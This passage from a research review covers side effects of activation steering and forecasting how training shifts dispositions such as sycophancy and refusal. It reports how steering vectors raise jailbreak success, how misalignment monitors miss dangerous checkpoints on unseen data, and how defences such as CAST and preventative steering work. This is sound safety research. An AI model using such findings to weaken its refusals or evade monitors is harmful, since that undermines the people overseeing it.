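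In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such matrices for 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. The behaviours include using analogies, making minimal changes to code, showing empathy, detecting harmful intent and refusing strictly. Most concern ordinary assistance, so the results are better evidence about side effects in general than about honesty or refusal.

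### How to estimate an entry

For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues computed a direction as the difference in means from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They added every direction at the same middle layer of a given model.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As they increased the steering strength, the target trait typically became stronger and then weaker, while coherence fell throughout. Ong and colleagues therefore looked for the widest range of strengths at which steering with each direction still produced fluent, unrepetitive text. In Gemma 3 4B, the largest vector they could add was 0.8% to 6% as long as a typical activation. In Qwen2.5 7B it was 30% to 80% as long, so effect sizes in the two models aren't comparable.

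They then steered the model at five strengths within this range and, at each strength, sampled four replies to each of 96 prompts. The prompts came from six sets, including coding problems, angry customers and borderline harmful requests, because a behaviour can change only on prompts where it could appear. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

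For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour $j$ as the strength of steering towards behaviour $i$ increased. The slope $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ is the change in score per unit of strength. The entry is the average slope times the width $w_i$ of the range:

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \cdot \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96} \hat\beta_{ijp}$$

For example, if the range is −0.06 to 0.06 and the average slope is 2, the entry is $0.12 \times 2 = 0.24$ points. A behaviour counted as steerable only if its own score moved reliably in the intended direction. In each model, 47 to 52 behaviours qualified, and the others were used only as columns.

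Ong and colleagues tested whether each average slope in the matrix differed from zero, correcting for the thousands of tests. They also rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, and the entries in the two versions correlated at 0.73 to 0.86. Steering with random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength changed scores by only about 0.007 points, although this control covered just six entries. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first on the replies it rescored.

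One of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The researcher's and judge's rankings agreed well enough to meet the planned standard for only four behaviours, including empathy and harmful-intent detection. The matrices reproducibly measure what the judge detects, but this may not always be the behaviour named in the column.

### One pattern behind most of the effects

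Side effects were very common:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered reliably | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Side effects that were significant | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Pairs with opposite signs in the two orders | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variance explained by cosine similarity | 6.1% | 0.9% | 19.4% |
| Variance explained by the best variant of cosine | 21.5% | 23.2% | 19.4% |

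On average, steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others, but the number varied widely between vectors. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards initiative (volunteering suggestions) affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards harmful-intent detection affected nine. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest in Gemma 3 4B exceeded one point. Because a third to a half of all pairs of behaviours show a significant effect, finding one between two particular behaviours is weak evidence of a special relationship.

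A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It runs from terse replies to elaborate ones with examples, explanations and unrequested suggestions. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, steering towards initiative raised the score for giving examples by 0.91 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered it by 0.92.

Such a pattern gives each steered behaviour a push $a_i$ towards elaboration and each measured behaviour a sensitivity $b_j$ to it, so that

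$$\Delta_{ij} \approx a_i\, b_j$$

Reply length alone accounts for at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern mostly reflects the replies' content. The pattern also seems to come from steering, since the leading pattern in the scores of unsteered replies explains only 9% to 10% of their variance. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because each matrix entry averages over 1,920 replies, which removes much of the random variation found in individual replies' scores.

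Between 43% and 50% of the significant effects are due more to something other than elaboration. For four core safety behaviours, elaboration accounts for 60% of the squared size of the significant effects in Qwen2.5 7B, but only 41% to 43% in the Gemma models. A researcher who finds that a vector weakens refusal in Qwen should therefore check whether it simply made the model elaborate more or less.

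### Opposite effects in the two orders

Among pairs of behaviours where steering either one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Nearly all of these opposite-sign pairs passed a stricter test of both signs, so measurement error is unlikely to explain them.

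The elaboration pattern alone could produce such a result, so opposite signs don't require two separate mechanisms. Suppose thoroughness has a push towards elaboration of $a = 1$ and a sensitivity to it of $b = 0.5$. Uncertainty disclosure might have a sensitivity of $b = 0.6$, because longer replies have more room for caveats, but a push of $a = -0.4$, because models write shorter answers when they are uncertain. Steering towards thoroughness then changes uncertainty disclosure by $1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$, while steering towards uncertainty disclosure changes thoroughness by $-0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.2$.

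### The measured failure of cosine similarity

Ong and colleagues fitted a line to predict side effects from cosine similarity, leaving out one behaviour at a time and testing the line on the effects involving that behaviour. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance. Adjusting it for how much activations vary along each direction improved the predictions in the Gemma models but not in Qwen, and no variant explained more than 23%. Choosing the best variant also requires the measured matrix of side effects, which the forecast is supposed to replace.

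Ong and colleagues emphasize asymmetry, but it explains only part of why cosine predicts side effects poorly. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, cosine gives the same prediction for the effect of steering one behaviour on another as for the reverse. If the true effects are 0.3 and −0.1, the best single prediction is 0.1, which is off by 0.2 for each. However, the symmetric part of the matrices, in which each pair of effects is replaced by its average, makes up 59% to 65% of their total squared size. A perfect symmetric measure could therefore have explained more than half of the variation, and cosine explained far less. Most of what it missed must come from how later layers use the activations.

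Developers sometimes check a vector's safety by measuring its cosine with the refusal direction. For this check to be useful, the cosine would need a clearly positive correlation with the vector's measured effect on refusal. In these matrices, the correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and none of the 95% intervals extended above 0.19. A low cosine was therefore no evidence that a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

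### Forecasts by propagation

Ong and colleagues' alternative treats the steered behaviour and the measured one differently. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model, compared with about 128,000 steered ones for the full matrix. From these replies they learn two things:

1. A linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from activations four or five layers after the steering layer.
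2. A matrix $W$ that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steering layer.

The forecast for steering with $v_i$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

The matrix $W$ estimates what the added vector $v$ becomes after the intervening layers, and the probe $r$ estimates how much of behaviour $j$ the result contains. For example, $v = (1, 0)$ and $r = (0, 1)$ are perpendicular, so comparing them directly predicts no effect. If the intervening layers add half of the first number to the second, then $Wv = (1, 0.5)$ and the forecast is 0.5. Swapping the behaviours changes both the vector and the probe, so the forecast can differ depending on which behaviour is steered.

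To test the method, Ong and colleagues predicted how each steered behaviour would affect the others and computed the rank correlation with the measured effects. They included only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognize reliably:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Propagation | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
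| Steering the model, then applying the same probes | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar measured behaviour | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

Propagation clearly predicts side effects better than cosine does, but much better predictions are possible. In the third row, the probes did little better with the real change in activations than with the predicted one, which suggests that most of the error lies in the probes. When Ong and colleagues refitted the readouts to measured side effects, the correlation for new steering vectors rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract, which is another case where reading a behaviour differs from controlling it.

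For the 10% of side effects that propagation predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine did almost as well on the 10% it ranked highest, at 66%, 75% and 67%, and a matched comparison found no statistically significant differences between the methods. Propagation's practical advantage is that it also covers behaviours without a working steering direction.

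The method is also poor at finding the largest effects. Their size depends mostly on the measured behaviour, so a list of the behaviours that change most on average finds them better, although making that list requires measuring a matrix first. Propagation beat these averages on the four core safety behaviours but lost to them on a broader set of ten, in both models with reported results.

### Different side effects for the same target

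Ong and colleagues made every vector in the same way, so their matrices can't show whether a side effect belongs to the behaviour or to the method. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered the models to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Their summary of the side effects, which they call entanglement, is

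$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers all datasets outside the target. Changes of +3 and −4 points give an entanglement of about 3.5. Squaring discards the sign, and random variation also adds to the total, so small values may mean no effect at all.

In Llama 3.1 8B, two steering methods were about equally effective at reducing one kind of hallucination, false claims that neither the prompt nor the training text supports. One method used the first principal component of contrasting activations, and the other used a difference in means from multiple-choice prompts. The first also made the model contradict the supplied text less often, but the second made it do so more often. The side effect therefore depends on more than the target behaviour. The methods also add their vectors at different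 tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

Suppressing refusal usually made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong the conversation, but hardly affected their reasoning. It severely damaged moral judgement in Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed it in Qwen2.5 7B. The Llama result agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that ablating the refusal direction lowered that model's accuracy on moral questions.

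Siu and colleagues suggest that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so a vector for one feature inevitably overlaps with others, but their experiments don't test this hypothesis. They also found that steering only on prompts resembling the target often reduced side effects. This is useful in practice because it leaves other prompts unsteered, but it doesn't separate the behaviours when steering is on.

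### Steering vectors that weaken refusal

If suppressing refusal makes models more sycophantic, steering towards sycophancy might also weaken refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that it generally does. They steered six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, then measured how often the models complied with 100 harmful requests, either plain or inside simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait and model, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

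Cosine similarity to the refusal direction was an excellent predictor here, unlike in Ong and colleagues' matrices. With a jailbreak that dictates the start of the reply, it explained 85% to 91% of the variance between vectors in five models, but only 2% in Qwen2.5 3B.

Both teams tested Qwen2.5 7B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the conflict. But their measurements were quite different. Li and colleagues followed Arditi and colleagues in choosing a refusal direction by its effect on refusal, and counted compliance with harmful requests. Ong and colleagues took a direction from one fixed layer and averaged refusal scores over six sets of prompts, most of which gave the model no reason to refuse. The high figures also rest on few vectors. The correlation and p-value for Qwen2.5 3B imply about nine per model, so a few vectors that overlap strongly with the refusal direction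 could determine the fit. Cosine may work for such vectors but fail for the much wider range of behaviours in the matrices.

Even where a steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted its effect on attack success, the overlap between the two caused only part of that effect. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each vector before steering, the average change in attack success shrank by only 15% to 25% in five models and 11% in Qwen2.5 3B.

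These results are compatible if refusal depends on several directions and the steering vectors tend to change them together. Suppose the strength of refusal is $x_1 + 2x_2$, and each steering vector contributes $(-c, -2c)$ with a different $c$. The effect on refusal is $-c - 4c = -5c$. The component along the first direction is proportional to $c$, so it predicts the effect perfectly. Removing that component still leaves $-4c$, or 80% of the effect. A cosine can therefore be a good predictor of a side effect on refusal without identifying its cause.

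### Removing the safety cost

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use optimization to find the direction to remove. Their method, CAST, removes the component of a steering vector $v$ along a learned unit vector $\hat r$, then rescales the result to the original length. $\hat r$ is optimized to make refusal of harmful requests as likely as possible under two constraints: on prompts about the target behaviour, the output must stay close to that of the original steered model, and on harmless prompts, refusal must not become more likely than without steering. The weight on each constraint rises whenever the current vector violates it.

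Li and Kasneci steered three models towards corrigibility (accepting correction by people), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average percentage of successful attacks across these behaviours, on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak:

| Steering vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
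| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| CAST | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

CAST also worked on three kinds of jailbreak that weren't in its training data. The change in the target behaviour was on average 105% of the original in Qwen2.5 7B, 88% in Qwen2.5 14B and 113% in Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by at most about 3 percentage points over the unsteered model.

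### Shared mechanism or impure vector

A steering vector may weaken refusal because the target behaviour and refusal share a mechanism, in which case any vector that strengthens the behaviour should weaken refusal. Alternatively, the examples used to extract the vector may also have differed in something relevant to refusal, and the vector captured that difference too. Li and Kasneci favour the second explanation and conclude that a separable component of the vector weakens refusal.

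Their results are strong evidence against a strict version of the first account, because they include vectors that strengthened the behaviours without the side effects. The results are weaker evidence that each original vector mixed a useful part with a harmful one, because the method is more flexible than "removing a component" suggests. With the right choice of $\hat r$, removing the component and rescaling can turn $v$ into any vector of the same length less than 90° away from it.

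For example, let the first number of a vector be its effect on the target behaviour and the second its effect on refusal. The vector $(4, -3)$ strengthens the behaviour by 4 and weakens refusal by 3. Removing its component along $(0, -1)$ gives $(4, 0)$, and rescaling to the original length of 5 gives $(5, 0)$. This example illustrates the impure-vector account. It also shows that the target effect can rise above 100% of its original value only because rescaling lengthens the remaining part.

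Removing the component along $(0.6, -0.8)$ instead gives $(1.12, 0.84)$, which rescales to $(4, 3)$. The vector now strengthens refusal by as much as it used to weaken it, with the same effect on the behaviour. CAST rewards this outcome, and in both Qwen models attacks succeeded less often than without steering. In such cases the optimizer has added a push towards refusal as well as removing the push against it. This dissociation comes from a search, so it doesn't show that the behaviours normally change separately.

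The share of the target effect lost to the correction is more informative. For power-seeking in Qwen2.5 14B, the original vector raised attack success by 9.9 percentage points. Under the tightest constraint on the target effect, CAST turned this into a reduction of 2.7 points and kept 93% of the effect on power-seeking. Loosening the constraint reduced attack success by only another 1.3 points, but the effect on power-seeking fell to 40% of the original. Most of the reduction in attack success was therefore possible with little loss of the target effect.

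The directions that CAST learned for the three behaviours were also related, with cosines of 0.24 to 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions from Qwen2.5 7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that had not been used to learn them. This reduced the increase in attack success caused by the vector from 10.6 points to 4.7. The reduction is better evidence of a common impurity than CAST's success on the vectors it was trained on.

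The sycophancy vector is the clearest evidence against a shared mechanism. The original vector raised the sycophancy score by only 0.05 on a 10-point scale, too little to explain a 10.6-point rise in successful attacks. After CAST, the vector raised sycophancy by 0.23 and lowered attack success by 5.5 points. Both changes in sycophancy are small, and this is one vector in one model. But the version that raised sycophancy more also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, so something else in the original vector probably weakened refusals.

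## Tests of whether internal structure predicts what training changes

Ong and colleagues forecast the side effects of steering, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. To predict the side effects of training, we need to know how a weight change that improves one behaviour affects another.

### The first-order prediction

Let $\theta$ stand for all of a model's weights and $L_A$ for its loss on a set of training data $A$. Let $b$ be a number that measures a disposition, such as how much more probable a refusal is than a compliant answer. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L_A$. If the step is small, the change in $b$ is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

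$$\Delta b \approx -\eta\, \nabla b \cdot \nabla L_A$$

Training on $A$ strengthens the disposition if the inner product of the gradients is negative, weakens it if the inner product is positive, and leaves it unchanged if the gradients are perpendicular. Whether two dispositions change together therefore depends on how much their gradients overlap in weight space, which has billions of dimensions, and not directly on how similar their activations are.

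The same rule can help developers choose which tasks to train together. *ChemOPD* (2026) applies it to chemistry tasks, where a positive inner product between the gradients of two tasks' losses predicts that training on one will reduce the loss on the other. It groups tasks by the cosine similarity of their gradients, so that tasks with large gradients don't dominate.

A model with two weights shows how the rule works. Suppose its eagerness to please is $h = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ is how strongly the user seeks approval and $x_2$ is how harmful the request is. Eagerness works against refusal, so let the strength of refusal be $b = 1 - h$. Now train the model to flatter users who want praise for something harmless. These examples have $x = (1, 0)$, and the loss is $L_A = -h$, so $\nabla L_A = (-1, 0)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, one step raises $w_1$ by 0.1 and has these effects on harmful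 requests:

| Harmful request | $x$ | $\nabla b$ | $\nabla b \cdot \nabla L_A$ | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With emotional pressure | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | −0.1 |
| Plainly worded | (0.3, 1) | (−0.3, −1) | 0.3 | −0.03 |

Training weakens refusal mostly under pressure, but steering would suggest an equal effect on both requests, because adding 0.1 directly to $h$ lowers refusal by 0.1 for each.

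The reason is that a weight's gradient depends on its input. For a layer that computes $h = Wx$, one training example and one test prompt contribute

$$\nabla_W L_A \cdot \nabla_W b = \left(\frac{\partial L_A}{\partial h} \cdot \frac{\partial b}{\partial h}\right)\,(x_A \cdot x_b)$$

The first factor measures whether training pushes the layer's output in a direction that matters for the disposition. The second measures whether the layer receives similar inputs from the training example and the test prompt. Comparing two directions at one layer captures at most part of what these factors measure, so it is only a proxy for joint change.

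### How well the proxies and the first step work

Cosine similarity only partly predicts whether a probe will transfer, which should be easier to predict than the effects of training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites a study by Azizian and colleagues in which the cosine similarity between truthfulness probes correlated at 0.59 with their accuracy on each other's tasks, so it accounted for about 35% of the variance in that accuracy.

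Measuring which parts of a network two tasks rely on is closer to measuring their gradients. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one task damaged another more when the two shared more causally important components. But overlap doesn't explain differences between models. Fine-tuning on Yelp reviews improved GPT-2 by 47% on another sentiment task with 45% overlap, and improved Llama 2 7B by 94.5% with only 17% overlap.

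The gradient rule is exact only for an infinitely small step. *Model Merging* (2026) derives an error proportional to $\eta^2$ for training over several epochs, and finds in image models that the first epoch's gradient dominates the rest of training. This is encouraging, but in Qwen2.5-Coder models, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) found no gradient relationship between insecure code and broadly harmful outputs until fine-tuning had made the models misaligned. A forecast from the original model would miss that effect. Nadaf's first-step forecast did show a small but consistent difference between insecure and educational code before training.

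Some overlap between gradients is accidental and may shrink as models grow. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient for a separate task. It was about 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and practically 0 in one with 1 billion. If this trend continues in larger models, unrelated dispositions should interfere with each other less. But both models are much smaller than any of the chat models in which researchers have compared dispositions.

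### Training a model to flatter without learning flattery

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* tests whether reducing one disposition in training improves another. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen3.5 2B, 9B and 35B-A3B on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary instruction examples, which made each model much more sycophantic. They then repeated the training while adding a sycophancy feature to the activations, and removed the feature before testing.

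This is a form of preventative steering, a method from Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors. It relies on the same kind of compensation that may explain Drake and Eberstadt's result, and Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a simple model. Let $a_0$ be the initial strength of the trait, $a^\dagger$ the strength that the training examples require, and $\beta$ the amount added. If $w$ is the pressure to fit the examples and $\rho$ is the resistance to change, the weights learn a strength of

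$$a = \frac{w\,(a^\dagger - \beta) + \rho\, a_0}{w + \rho}$$

With $w = 3$, $\rho = 1$, $a^\dagger = 4$ and $a_0 = 0$, ordinary training leaves a strength of 3. Adding 2 during training leaves 1.5, and subtracting 2 leaves 4.5.

The chosen feature clearly affected sycophancy. In steering tests on the 2B model without training, adding the feature turned 87.7% of independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 57.4% of sycophantic answers independent. Small positive injections during training reduced sycophancy afterwards, and small negative ones increased it. In every model, the feature separated these two outcomes better than any of three random features injected at the same small strengths.

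Reducing sycophancy did not clearly increase refusal. At an injection strength of 5, the 35B model gave sycophantic answers to 131 of 400 prompts, compared with 345 after ordinary fine-tuning, a reduction of 62.0%. It refused 242 of 296 harmful requests instead of 237, an increase of 2.1%. A difference of five requests could easily be chance, and random directions could match or exceed it. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 percentage points, but refusals also fell by 7.1 points. Increasing sycophancy with negative injections didn't consistently weaken refusal either.

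This failure is more surprising because the contrast between compliance and refusal was partly built into the feature. One of the seven kinds of conversation the researchers used to find it consisted of harmful requests, where the sycophantic answer complied and the independent one refused. Yet injecting the feature during training had little consistent effect on direct refusal.

### Refusal under pressure

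Wang and colleagues then added a short appeal to each harmful request. Some appeals praised the assistant or asked for its trust, while others expressed dependence or disappointment. The table gives the percentage of requests refused without and with this pressure. The injection strengths are 10, 80 and 30 for the three models in order:

| Model | Training | Refused without pressure | Refused under pressure |
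|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 41.9 | 65.2 |
| 2B | Sycophantic answers | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| 2B | Same, with injection | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| 9B | None | 87.2 | 90.9 |
| 9B | Sycophantic answers | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| 9B | Same, with injection | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| 35B | None | 88.9 | 91.9 |
| 35B | Sycophantic answers | 80.4 | 64.2 |
| 35B | Same, with injection | 85.8 | 90.5 |

In the 35B model, injection raised refusals under pressure from 190 to 268 (41.1%), restoring nearly all of the 82 that sycophantic training had removed. Comparing this with the 2.1% gain in direct refusals is somewhat misleading, because the two figures come from different injection strengths. At the higher strength, direct refusals rose by 16. There were also fewer direct refusals to recover, because sycophantic training had removed only 25.

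The difference between the two situations is clearer in the 9B model. Injection restored 43 of the 75 refusals lost under pressure, while direct refusals fell by another five. The 2B model doesn't fit this pattern. Its direct refusals rose even more than its refusals under pressure, although they had fallen at the lower injection strength.

A paired comparison supports the idea that injection specifically helps models under pressure. Wang and colleagues looked only at requests that both the injected model and the ordinary fine-tuned one refused without pressure. Under pressure, the injected models gave harmful help 12.6, 12.2 and 23.0 percentage points less often than the ordinary fine-tuned ones. Better refusal without pressure can't explain this, because both models had refused all these requests.

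The two-weight example shows how such a coupling can appear in one situation and not another. Training on flattery mostly changes how the model responds to cues that the user wants approval, and a plainly worded request contains few such cues. In both larger models, sycophantic training weakened refusal about three times as much under pressure as without it. Alternatively, pressure might bring every request closer to the point where the model complies, so any weakening of refusal shows up first under pressure. This is less likely because the original models refused slightly more requests under pressure than without it.

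It is less certain that sycophancy is the right name for the cause. The appeals also included instructions to answer directly, and several included instructions not to refuse, so the training may have affected obedience to instructions more than eagerness to please. Wang and colleagues describe the recipes with stronger positive injection as exploratory, and they report no results for random directions in the test under pressure. They also didn't measure whether the models still recognized the requests as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that their models still did so after fine-tuning had removed their refusals.

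### Gradient cosines measured before training

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, looked for a way to tell in advance whether preventative steering will work. For each token of the training text, they computed how the loss depends on the residual-stream activation $h$, and compared the direction that would reduce the loss with a persona vector $v$:

$$C = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\ v\right)$$

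The sign of the average shows whether training pushes the activations towards the trait (positive) or away from it (negative). The gradient is with respect to activations, not weights, so it relates to the first factor in the formula for a layer. It does not show whether the effect will carry over to prompts unlike the training examples.

In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, training on "evil" answers gave an average cosine of 0.0122 with the evil vector, compared with nearly zero for a random vector. Adding the evil vector at a strength of 2 during training made the average −0.0214. The vector supplied more of the trait than the examples required, so training pushed in the opposite direction. Once the vector was removed after training, the model scored 33.3 out of 100 for evil, compared with 91.7 when no vector had been added during training. Adding a random vector or a sycophancy vector of the same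 length hardly lowered the score.

The more interesting forecast is about using one trait's vector to protect against another. Adding the evil vector at a strength of 5 produced clearly negative cosines for both evil and sycophancy. Adding the sycophancy vector did so for sycophancy, but the cosine for evil stayed at 0.007 in the layer where they added the vector. The sycophancy vector should therefore protect only against sycophancy, while the evil vector should protect against both. Trait scores after training matched this forecast:

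| Vector added during training | Evil score after evil data | Sycophancy score after sycophantic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 94.1 |
| Evil, strength 1.5 | 44.5 | 80.6 |
| Evil, strength 5 | not reported | 59.2 |
| Sycophancy, strength 1.5 | 87.1 | 56.2 |
| Sycophancy, strength 5 | 81.4 | not reported |

The cosine between the two persona vectors couldn't have predicted this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. The vectors are also about equally long, so length doesn't explain it. But this is one pair of traits in one model, and the evil vector gave much protection against sycophancy only at high strength. At strengths of 3 or more, it also stopped the model from learning to write in capital letters when the evil examples used them. Some of its protection against sycophancy might therefore come from hindering learning in general.

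### Exceptions to the gradient forecast

Grant and colleagues repeated the measurement for six traits in Qwen2.5 7B and for evil in three other models. Preventative steering turned the cosine negative every time, but the size of the change didn't predict how well the defence worked. For hallucination in Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine changed a lot, but the trait score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. For the tendency to answer in Spanish, the change vanished at the usual strength, yet the defence still worked.

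Qwen3 4B was more predictable in that the score fell much further for the trait whose cosine changed sign. For hallucination, the cosine was already negative without any defence, and adding the vector hardly lowered the score. For talking like a pirate, the cosine changed from positive to negative, and the score fell from 95.2 to 2.5.

The sign of the cosine can also be a poor guide to the effect of training without a defence. In Qwen2.5 7B, sycophantic data gave a slightly negative cosine (−0.0013), but training on it still raised the sycophancy score to 94.1. The model must have learned the trait through something other than the initial push along the sycophancy vector.

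Grant and colleagues also changed the gradient during one epoch of training on evil answers. When they forced its component along the evil vector to push away from the trait, the evil score fell from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it to push towards evil during training on normal answers raised the score from 0 to 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had no effect. The evil direction therefore has a causal effect, although pushing towards evil also made many replies incoherent.

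Removing the component entirely barely helped, leaving the evil score at 89.6. A developer therefore can't prevent the trait just by stopping gradients from acting along its vector. As in Nadaf's attempt to protect a persona subspace, training can evidently produce the same behaviour in another way, which a forecast based on one direction will miss.

Inoculation prompting, a related defence, adds text to the training prompts that tells the model to show the bad trait. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the evil score to 0.9, while preventative steering lowered it only to 55.8, even though inoculation prompting changed the cosine less. On Qwen2.5 7B, some prompts asking for sycophancy protected well against evil, but the sycophancy vector did not. Prompts can therefore reveal relationships between traits that a vector misses.

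### A map of seven traits

If dispositions tend to change together, we might be able to use their directions to identify the groups. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for seven traits in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations just before the reply under system prompts that encouraged the trait and under those that discouraged it.

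Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility formed one group. Sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence formed another, at least in three of the models. The table gives the average cosines:

| Model | Within the honesty group | Within the sycophancy group | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.371 | 0.294 | −0.381 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.384 | 0.207 | −0.336 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.244 | 0.007 | −0.202 |
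| Gemma 2 9B | 0.381 | 0.367 | −0.454 |

These cosines are far larger than random directions would produce, but the prompts may explain much of the grouping. One prompt that discourages power-seeking describes the model as "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", so the directions for power-seeking and corrigibility are almost guaranteed to oppose each other. More generally, the prompts for the first group describe a good assistant and their opposites describe a bad one, so a shared good-assistant component could produce these cosines even if the traits had nothing else in common.

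The matrix therefore suggests that the models represent descriptions of good assistants in related ways, but it doesn't show that training a model to be more honest will make it less harmful.

### Detecting emergent misalignment during training

Nghiem and colleagues saved checkpoints every ten steps to see how training moves a model through this space. At each checkpoint, they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average had moved along each trait direction since the start. In 48 runs on four datasets, a single pattern, in which harmlessness and helpfulness fell and power-seeking rose, explained 78.6% of the variance in the final positions. Correcting for the overlap between the trait directions lowered this to 56.9%.

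In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics problems moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Apparent declines in harmlessness along these directions may therefore also accompany ordinary fine-tuning.

The seven measurements together were more informative. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the misalignment rate, then tested it on three other datasets. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scoreable answers were misaligned. The table compares their monitor with others, which sometimes used a different statistical model:

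| Information used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| An "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

A random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used random directions, so the choice of traits matters. The choice of statistical model also matters, since a linear model using the same seven traits missed 16.6% and wrongly flagged 21.1%.

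A matched experiment provides good evidence that the monitor detects more than the amount of training. The models trained on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or safe answers. In Llama, training on the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but caused almost no misalignment. Across the four models, the monitor wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

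However, the monitor usually detects misalignment as it happens. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged four before the model crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four later. A developer could use it to decide when to run a more expensive evaluation, but couldn't rely on it for early warning.

The monitor also depends heavily on having been trained on similar data. The two new datasets that caused misalignment consisted of bad financial and professional advice, and the monitor had already been trained on bad medical advice. When the researchers left the medical data out of its training and tested the monitor on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. A monitor trained on the smaller models also missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen2.5 14B. Retraining it on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

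The monitor's success also doesn't establish that the seven dispositions change together. It predicts a single misalignment rate, and three directions (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) were enough to reproduce all its decisions. The most useful traits differed between models, and rankings of the traits by usefulness typically showed almost no agreement.

### A forecast from behaviour

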